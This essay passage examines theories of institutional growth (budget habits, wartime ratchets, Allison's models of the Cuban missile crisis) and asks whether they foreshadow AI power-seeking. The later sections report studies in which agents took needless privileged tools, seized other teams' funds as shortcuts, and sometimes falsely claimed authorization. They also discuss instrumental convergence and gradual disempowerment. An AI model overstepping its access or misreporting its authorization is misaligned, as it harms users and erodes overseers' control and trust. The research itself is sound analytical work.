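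William Nordhaus (2008) tested for the cost disease in American industries between 1948 and 2001. When an industry's productivity grew a percentage point more slowly than others', its prices rose about a percentage point faster. This strongly supports the cost disease in general. The evidence for government is weaker because statisticians often measure public services by what they cost, which makes it hard to tell whether productivity has stagnated.

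### What stays after an emergency

In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman noticed that British government spending grew in jumps. It was about 12 percent of national product in 1913 and about 24 percent in the late 1920s, long after the First World War ended. They argued that people accept taxes in wartime that they would have refused before, and then get used to them. Robert Higgs extended the argument to government powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The United States began withholding income tax from most paychecks in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and it still withholds the tax today.

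The ratchet effect doesn't always keep spending high after a war. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 percent at the height of the Second World War, but was below 12 percent by 1948. Some of the spending that remains after a war also still meets a demand, because veterans need pensions and lenders expect interest. Only spending that continues after all such needs have ended looks like habit, and identifying it requires detailed accounts.

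### Two cities with the same request

The hypothetical parks department from the start of this account went from 10 million dollars to 16.3 million in ten years. If the city's population grew by 1.5 percent a year and wages by 2.5 percent, then keeping up the same service for each resident would have taken

$$10 \times 1.015^{10} \times 1.025^{10} \approx 14.9$$

million dollars. Demand and wages seem to account for 4.9 million of the 6.3 million increase, and the ten percent habit for the rest.

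But that division is misleading, because the officer would have asked for ten percent more even if nobody had moved to the city, and the council might have granted half of it anyway. Habit and demand predict nearly the same budget in a growing city, but different budgets in a city that is losing people. If the population falls by 1.5 percent a year, the same service per resident costs only 11 million dollars after ten years. If the department's budget still reaches 16.3 million, the number of residents can't explain most of the growth, though those who remain might want better parks.

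### Four tests

The same approach works for the other explanations. A researcher looks for situations in which they predict different behavior.

| What happens | Plan | Habit | Selection | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops paying | Behavior changes soon | It changes late or never | Each organization carries on, but those that still grow take over | Growth continues while users want more |
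| Something new comes up | The response fits it | The old response returns | Responses vary and some survive | Growth follows the users |
| Someone reads the records | They mention the gain | They cite last year or the manual | They may give any reason | They mention workloads and waiting lists |
| The practice hurts the organization | It stops | It continues | Its users shrink or close | It continues if users insist |

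Changing the payoff is probably the best of these tests, because it doesn't depend on what anyone says. When the council threatened to audit large requests, the fire chief asked for less and the parks officer didn't. But timing matters, as it did with the Justice Department's unspent money, because a researcher who looks years later may mistake a new habit for a calculation. A planner may also stick to an old request on purpose, because the council may trust a department more if it can predict what the department will do.

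Records of people's intentions can mislead. Few officials write down that they want a larger department, and those who do want one may sincerely believe that the public needs it. In Alchian's example, employers truthfully said they hadn't adjusted to higher wages, but their industry still adjusted through selection among firms.

Continuing a harmful practice is good evidence of habit only if the practice harms the people who decide to continue it. The managers whose firms won lawsuits kept buying poor businesses, which hurt their shareholders but helped the managers stay in charge.

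### Missiles in a familiar pattern

*Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known attempt to explain governments' actions by their routines. It examines the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States learned from spy-plane flights that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

The Soviet crews had worked hard to hide the shipments, lowering trucks into the ships' holds to load them and covering the cargo with tarpaulins. Yet they built the sites in the pattern they used at home. In September an American intelligence officer noticed that antiaircraft missiles in western Cuba stood in the same trapezoid that protected long-range missile bases in the Soviet Union. This observation helped persuade the Americans to send the flight that found the missiles. Hiding a weapon and then laying out its defenses in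 a shape the enemy knows makes little sense as strategy. Allison attributed the contradiction to separate organizations following their own routines, one for secrecy and the other for building sites.

Allison called this way of explaining events Model II. In this model, leaders choose from a short list of things their organizations already know how to do, and the organizations fill in the details. The best prediction of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. In his account, the US Navy at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning in late November 1941, but it did the same things on December 7 as it had the day before. Model I explains a government's acts as the choices of one person seeking the best means to a goal, and Model III explains them as the outcome of bargaining among officials.

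President Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles in Cuba alone. The Air Force drew up an attack of as many as 500 sorties that would also hit airfields and storage depots, and its general wouldn't promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would destroy them all. A week later, after Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, civilian experts found that moving a missile would take six days.

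Allison thought that such organizations also have standing rules about their own size. He listed outcomes that the Air Force acted to avoid, including any year without an increase in money or staff and any fall in its share of the military budget. Kennedy's first budget raised the Air Force's funds by about 4 percent but reduced its share, and the Air Force protested loudly. It would have had less reason to protest if it had wanted only more money. The protest looks like the result of a rule of thumb for protecting power, but officers could also have chosen it after careful thought if they expected future budgets to depend on the Air Force's share.

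Another of Allison's examples is harder to explain by habit. Officials decided on October 4 to photograph western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later. In the meantime, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly, and Air Force pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. The two organizations were fighting for control of future spy flights, which takes some planning. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complain that Model II mixes simple routines with conflicts like this one, which makes it hard to know what the model assumes.

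### Was it a routine or a bad plan?

Soviet documents released since then suggest another reason the missiles were so easy to find. Radchenko and Zubok recount in *Blundering on the brink* that Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba in 1962 and told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that palm trees would hide the missiles. Biryuzov was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. Seven weeks later, officers flew over the proposed sites and saw that the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. They told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

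A page from the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which introduces some of the documents, describes equipment that rusted and blew fuses in the tropical climate. Troops asked for replacements throughout the spring and summer, but Moscow did nothing until August.

Khrushchev had a plan, but it rested on a false report. An outside observer would have seen the same exposed missiles whether the cause was a routine or a mistake, so a senseless act is weaker evidence of habit than Allison's argument requires. Here the records test worked better than guessing from the behavior, but the false report about palm trees can't explain the trapezoid. That layout may still have come from a routine, or there may have been good engineering reasons for it, as Bendor and Hammond allow for the missile sites.

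In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Bernstein argued that the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison revised with Philip Zelikow, failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unfixed.

### Simple rules that look clever

Bendor and Hammond show that Allison was wrong to assume that people who follow simple rules behave in simple, predictable ways. Flexible behavior is therefore not a reliable sign of planning.

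One example is "tit for tat", a strategy for games in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A player using it cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. The player therefore keeps cooperating with friendly opponents, retaliates against hostile ones and resumes cooperating when they do. An agency that followed this rule with other agencies might look diplomatic, although a clerk could apply it using only a record of what each agency did last.

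A fixed rule can even produce behavior that looks random. Let $x_t$ be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of an office's budget that goes to new projects, and let

$$x_{t+1} = 3.7\,x_t(1 - x_t).$$

Under this rule, a share that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.89, then 0.37, 0.86 and 0.44, and never settles down. Someone reading the accounts would probably assume there were fierce arguments every year. Bendor and Hammond don't claim any agency uses such a rule. The example shows only that erratic budgets can come from a rule as well as from deliberation.

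Their model of learning by experience is more realistic. An administrator has two ways of asking for money. One succeeds with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. After each success the administrator becomes more likely to use the same method again, and after each failure less likely. If successes and failures change the odds at the same speed, then in the long run the administrator uses the better method for a share

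$$\frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

of requests. With success rates of 80 and 60 percent, that comes to two-thirds. A planner who knew the success rates would use the better method every time. So the person acting on experience varies more than the person optimizing, and continued use of a method that everyone has had years to find inferior is a clue that nobody is calculating.

Bendor and Hammond also think Allison was unfair to routines. Allison compared organizations with a perfectly rational person, whereas Simon compared them with a real person, who can attend to only one thing at a time. Without existing routines, the United States would have had to invent every procedure that week and could hardly have run a blockade.

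A new situation therefore helps tell plans from habits only if the old rule and a fresh calculation would give different answers. The card players faced such a situation when later deals made their usual method longer than the alternative.

### When does a benefit explain a practice?

When a habit helps an organization grow, people may conclude that the organization has the habit because it brings growth. Philosophers call this a functional explanation because it explains a practice by its effects. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* describes a principle associated with the sociologist Robert Merton, under which benefits that nobody intended or noticed can explain the practice that produces them.

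Effects come after their causes, so a practice's benefits can explain why it persists only if they help sustain it. In biology, natural selection provides this feedback. Hollow bones help birds fly, good fliers leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit hollow bones. The social theorist Jon Elster argued that a functional explanation of a social practice needs a similar feedback loop, and that social scientists seldom show one.

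The parks department's delivery slip gave its storekeeper some control over suppliers. This control explains the slip's survival only if it helps keep the slip in use, for example because suppliers lobby for a storekeeper who signs quickly. If the storekeeper signs because a delivery feels unfinished without a signature, the control is a side effect.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanations in Marx's theory of history, thought Elster asked for too much. A naturalist before Darwin could have had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because these help them fly, without knowing how the bones came to be hollow. Cohen wanted evidence of a general law that a practice appears wherever it would have a certain effect. Suppose a researcher studies 40 cities and finds that departments pad their budget requests in the 20 where padding works and almost never in the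 other 20. For Cohen, this could be good evidence that departments pad because it works, even if nobody knows whether officials planned the padding or copied it.

Elster replied that something else might cause both the padding and its success. Councils in rich cities may accept padded requests because they have money to spare, and departments there may pad because their staff have time to think up projects. Padding would then succeed in those cities, but its success would not be the reason departments do it. In *Reply to comments*, Elster (1983) said he disagreed more deeply with Cohen than with some other critics because Cohen would do without knowledge of the mechanism altogether. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, thinks Elster's insistence on mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do.

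Elster's standard is more useful here because Cohen's law could hold whether officials calculated, learned by trial and error or lost their jobs for asking too little, and a researcher wants to tell these possibilities apart. For firms, reinvested profit provides a loop, which the replicator equation describes. For a city department, promotion might provide the loop, since officials whose requests succeed may be promoted and teach their juniors to ask in the same way. To show this, a researcher would have to follow who gets promoted and what their juniors then request.

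### Can a department have a plan of its own?

*Group Agency*, by Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011), sets out when an agency can literally be said to want to grow. An agent has goals and a picture of the world, and it acts on that picture to pursue those goals. A group counts as an agent if it does this as a group and keeps its judgments reasonably consistent over time.

A group's judgments can differ from its members'. Suppose three managers of a bakery agree to open a second shop if demand will last and their staff can run it.

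| | Will demand last? | Can the staff run it? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote on each of the two reasons and act on the results, the bakery opens a shop that two of them oppose. A researcher who interviewed the managers separately might conclude that nobody had planned the expansion, or that one manager had forced it through. The minutes would show that the group had decided on it for stated reasons. The records test therefore has to cover a group's decisions as well as its members' opinions.

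Like a person, a group can be an agent without doing everything deliberately. The parks department keeps accounts and honors its contracts, so it may well be an agent in those respects. But if nobody checks whether ten percent serves one of the department's goals, the department isn't aiming at growth. A group also doesn't need feelings to be an agent. List (2021), who compares groups with artificial systems, treats consciousness as a separate question that bears on moral status.

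### Applying the tests

The evidence for the main kinds of growth is uneven, and for some of the tests there is hardly any.

| | Does it change with the payoff? | Does it fit new situations? | Do records show the aim? | Does it persist at a cost? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Little direct evidence | In Canada, after four years of exact copying | Yes, a 335-step plan for building a network | Unclear | A plan that relies on routines |
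| Growth from spare managers | Slowly: Hercules sold casein for years despite poor results | Yes, as with its cellulose gum | Yes, regular reviews of what it could offer | Sometimes | A plan, with options limited by experience |
| Budget requests | Often not: 16 of 42 Oregon districts repeated a defeated budget | Federal agencies' rules sometimes shifted | Partly: Michigan department heads argued for their programs | Unclear | Habit in ordinary years, demand for many large rises |
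| Year-end spending | Yes, where agencies can keep the money | Unclear | Little direct evidence | Yes, but mostly at the public's expense | A response to the deadline, either planned or learned |

Budget requests are the most plausible example of habit, mainly because Davis and colleagues found no agencies that anticipated Congress. But habit explains the requests better than it explains the growth, since Congress still had to grant the money.

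Selection isn't the most likely explanation in any of the rows. It may have helped replication by eliminating outlets that departed from the chain's routines, but the chains had planned to expand before any outlet failed. Selection has less effect among government agencies, since a city rarely closes its parks department for requesting too small a budget.

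## How far do institutions serve as a precedent for AI systems?

In 2017, two science fiction writers compared companies with dangerous AI. Charles Stross called corporations old, slow AIs and argued that they all end up chasing revenue, whether they sell cars or life insurance. Ted Chiang wrote that technology companies already behaved like the machines their founders feared, because they pursued growth without the insight to ask whether it was a good idea.

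Both essays treat a company as a machine with a single goal. The parks department suggests a different comparison, because its ten percent rule brings in money even if nobody there is aiming at growth. The argument that AI systems could gain power in the same way has four premises:

1. A learned response can gain power even if the system that learned it doesn't represent power as a goal.
2. Training or everyday use can favor such responses.
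3. The responses can continue after they stop being useful.
4. Some of the limits that slow institutions down are weaker for AI.

Studying a city budget office can show that such habits are possible in an organization, but not that a neural network has them, so each premise also needs evidence from AI systems.

### Gaining access without a goal

Suppose a company trains an AI agent (a language model that can use other software to carry out tasks) on records of its engineers' work. The engineers always requested full control of a database so they wouldn't have to ask again later. The agent learns to request full control too. It now has more power than most of its tasks need, though it may not represent power as something worth having.

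An amortized strategy runs without using the goal that shaped it, so an AI system could clearly gain resources and control without a plan. It is less certain that real models work this way, because they can also represent goals and plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small language model move through simple text mazes toward a goal square. From the model's internal activity, they decoded a rough map of its position and the goal's, along with plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves broadly fitted the map.

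The maze study shows that a model can represent a goal without mentioning it, but not that the model had goals of its own, because the researchers had told it where to go. To establish that an AI system gains access purely out of habit, researchers would have to look inside it and find no sign that it represents control as something to gain. The maze study looked for positions and plans, which are much simpler than control.

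### What training rewards

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward, which may or may not involve gaining power. Suppose an agent can look up a customer's order in two ways. A narrow tool needs the exact order number and works 80 percent of the time. A broad tool can read every customer's records and works 95 percent of the time. If the agent is rewarded only for completed tasks, at one point each, the broad tool earns 0.95 points on average and the narrow one 0.80, so training favors the broad tool. If the trainers subtract more than 0.15 points for unnecessary access, training favors the narrow one.

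Current agents often take more access than they need. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and computer files. For each request, a model had to choose one of 20 "skills", written guides to particular kinds of task. Some skills gave much more access than others. Models chose too much access or gave no usable answer in 3 to 17 percent of cases when the request made the necessary access clear, and in 75 to 87 percent when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

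Reading a broadly worded request broadly isn't unreasonable, and nobody had told the models to minimize their access. They also returned only the name of a skill, so the results don't show what they were trying to achieve.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave models a clearer choice. In each of 544 simulated tasks, a model had six tools that could each do the whole job, three of which had more power than the job required. Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in over 30 percent of tasks, while three stayed below 10 percent. A model choosing at random would pick a powerful tool half the time on its first try, so a rate of 30 percent suggests carelessness about access rather than a preference for more of it.

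Several models turned to powerful tools more often after narrower ones failed, even though the failures, such as connection errors, had nothing to do with permissions. One model picked a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training could change this. Training two small models to refuse harmful requests made them much safer on such requests, but needless use of powerful tools fell only from 69 to 63 percent in one and rose from 50 to 61 percent in the other. Training that specifically rewarded finishing the job with narrow tools cut the rate in another small model from 65 to 27 percent and barely affected its scores on general tests. The tendency therefore depends heavily on what the training rewards, much as the parks department's habit depended on what the council granted.

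Training differs from competition among firms in one important way. A firm's routines can spread when the firm reinvests its profits, but an agent that gains access to a database doesn't get more copies of itself as a result. Its developer and customers decide how many copies to run, and they mostly care whether it does its job.

Customers could still favor power-gaining responses without meaning to. If agents with broad access finish more tasks, customers who compare agents only by finished tasks will choose those with broad access. But customers may stop using an agent if they notice that it has been reading private records. Selection for gaining resources is therefore weaker and less direct among models than among firms that reinvest their profits.

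### Habits that outlast their use

Some AI systems keep doing things that no longer help. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which a simple agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are options in the sense used here, so the agent kept gathering options it didn't use. Thorstad says the agent acquired a goal of collecting keys, but a habit would explain its behavior equally well.

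Arghal and colleagues found a weaker version of this in their language model. They put a key in a maze that had no door, so the key was useless, and the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of the model's wrong moves in this maze, 75 percent were toward the key. But the instructions had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have inferred that the key mattered.

A larger experiment found much less evidence of persistence. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as keeping a computing service within its budget. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's funds. The researchers also varied the rules and how useful the shortcut was. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of the 1,680 runs. Two models accounted for two-thirds of these cases,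 and two others never took the shortcut.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method available | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The models almost never took resources when the resources were useless. If they had been acting out of blind habit, they should have taken them about as often as when the resources were useful. This looks more like planning than habit on the payoff test from the previous section.

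But a habit can also depend on circumstances. A model could have learned to use whatever works once the approved method fails, and apply that rule without weighing anything. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, which fits a habit better than careful calculation. An agent that weighed the benefit of success against the harm of breaking a rule would probably break it more often when success mattered more.

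Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used other AI models to review the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 of them the model had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 78 of those, the model's messages linked the shortcut to that task. In 74, it had tried the approved method first. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, although some models wrongly reported that their actions had been authorized.

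A model's stated reason may not be its real one. If the stated reasons are true, though, these agents resemble the department heads in Michigan who asked for money because they were advocates for their programs. In that case, the agents took resources to finish a job, and neither blind habit nor a wish for power seems to be the best explanation.

### Copying a worker instead of teaching one

As Penrose argued, the need to train new people limits how fast a firm can grow. The firm in an earlier example that spent a tenth of its workers' time on teaching would need almost thirteen years to grow from 100 skilled workers to 1,000.

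An AI company with enough computers could add another 900 copies of an AI worker in a day. If each copy cost 3 dollars an hour to run, running the additional copies around the clock would cost about 24 million dollars a year. None of the existing copies would have to stop work to teach the new ones.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company in which AI does all the work, including management. Such a company could copy its best engineers, along with their judgment and unwritten knowledge, and could copy whole teams that had already worked well together. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Patel is only 25 percent confident in this picture.

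Exact copying would also weaken Yudkowsky's objection that companies pass on their traits too poorly to evolve, because identical copies of a model would start with the same habits, including any that nobody knew about. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen making a point similar to Yudkowsky's, that corporations can't clone themselves because they consist of people.

Identical copies are also easier to correct. If a developer discovers that a model requests too much access, it can retrain the model and replace every copy it runs within days. No government could change the habits of ten thousand budget officers that quickly. This advantage exists only if someone notices the problem and the developer still controls the copies.

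Cheap copying also speeds up growth more than it raises the limit on size. In the earlier restaurant chain example, removing all setup and training costs would raise the most profitable number of restaurants only from 26 to 30. An automated chain could reach that size much sooner but would then face the same shortage of customers. It would also need computers and electricity for its AI workers.

Patel expects markets to keep limiting automated firms, since a firm that plans badly will still lose money. But he also expects a worse version of the problem Michael Jensen described. The AI systems running a company would have almost complete information about it, while its shareholders would have no more than they do today. If those systems had learned to expand the company whenever it had spare cash, shareholders might find it even harder to tell a good investment from a wasteful one.

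Of the four premises, the one about weaker limits is therefore the best supported for training and copying. It is less convincing for demand, which remains a limit even with AI.

### Do habits escape Thorstad's criticism?

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticizes in detail the idea that AI systems will seek power because power is useful. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will pursue those things. The third is that many will pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

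Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might similarly value power without being willing to harm people for it. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show both that power would be useful to AI systems and that they will care very little about harming people to get it.

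Thorstad also challenges a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that, in certain simplified settings, an agent that stays switched on can reach more outcomes than one that is shut down, so staying on is at least as good as shutting down for most ways of assigning values to the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same reasoning, most ways of assigning values would then favor entering Dreamland.

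A sensible agent would presumably notice that different ways of counting sheep are much alike. If so, the number of outcomes it can reach is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad argues that we need to know how an agent learns and how it was trained before we can say which values it is likely to have.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to habits. Thorstad sets aside whether AI systems really have goals and try to achieve them as well as possible, and mainly objects that an agent may decide power isn't worth the harm. A system acting purely out of habit doesn't weigh the two. The parks officer never asks whether another ten percent is worth taking from the library, so caring about the library wouldn't necessarily change the request.

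But the rest of the criticism applies at least as strongly to habits as to values. A model's habits also depend on its training, so nobody can work out which ones it has by listing those that would be useful. A habit of asking for too much database access is also far less dangerous than one that could disempower humanity. The four premises don't establish how far such habits would go, so they don't support a prediction of catastrophe.

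Thorstad is also optimistic that broadly trained language models will understand which behavior is acceptable. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The experiments with agents give some reason for caution, because in 69 of the 83 confirmed shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, the model had opened a document setting out the relevant policy or limits before it acted. An agent that can state a rule, or has just read it, may still break it. However, the stakes in those tasks were far lower than in Thorstad's example, and most agents did follow the rules.

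### Institutions without people

Institutions contain people with aims of their own, so their growth may come from ambition rather than habit. Hercules's managers deliberately looked for new products, and the executives whose firms won lawsuits used the money to stay in charge. If ambition explains most institutional growth, the history of institutions is a poor precedent for AI systems that act out of habit, though it might be a better one for AI systems that plan.

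Replacing officials with AI could remove some of the reasons bureaucracies grow. An AI system that filled in the parks department's budget form would have no pension to protect and no promotion to compete for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) acknowledges that AI officials, if people controlled them successfully, would not take bribes or build up power of their own.

Yet they argue that replacing people would also be dangerous, since institutions serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labor. If AI did most of this work, institutions could keep growing while having less and less reason to serve people's interests.

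Suppose a city collects 100 million dollars a year, 80 million of it from taxes on its residents. If a fifth of them move away because the city treats them badly, it loses 16 million. If automated companies instead paid most of the city's taxes and residents paid only 10 million, the city would lose 2 million when a fifth of them left. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

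The effects of AI may spread from one part of society to another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, and the government would depend less on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

*Gradual Disempowerment* could be right even if no AI system ever sought power, either deliberately or out of habit. People would hand over work because AI did it better or more cheaply, and those who refused might lose out to competitors. The paper is a forecast based on incentives and historical comparisons, and the institutions it describes don't exist yet.

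Ambitious officials can make a bureau grow, but other officials can limit its growth by refusing orders, leaking documents or resigning. Replacing them all with AI systems would remove both a cause of growth and a limit on it. We can't tell from the historical record which effect would be larger, because every institution in it has depended on people.

### Mandates and unfamiliar situations

Many powerful institutions take much less than they could. A central bank, unlike a parks department, can create money. Yet the US Federal Reserve normally pays its profits to the Treasury, including more than 100 billion dollars in 2021. Critics accused it of stretching its mandate when it bought huge amounts of bonds after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, but from 2022 it reduced its holdings by more than 2 trillion dollars.

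A central bank is a reassuring precedent only if AI systems face similar constraints. The Federal Reserve publishes its accounts, the law requires it to hand over its surplus, and Congress can change its powers. Written limits may not be enough for AI agents. In a second test, Li and colleagues assigned each model a skill and gave it the full document describing what that skill allowed. The models still failed on 45 to 67 percent of requests, mostly by choosing tools outside the smallest set that would do the job. This standard is strict, since even a harmless unnecessary tool counts as a failure. Li and colleagues conclude that other software should enforce the limits, because models can't be trusted to apply them.

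Habits also tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, as the parks officer's did when the council threatened audits. An AI system that tried to take control of something important would face people who changed their passwords, cut off its access and tried other measures when those failed. A fixed response would probably fail against them. A system that can plan might do better, but then habit would no longer explain its success.

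This makes habit unlikely to lead to a sudden seizure of power, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that habit could lead to slow gains that nobody resists. The parks department grew for ten years without its officer having to outwit anyone.
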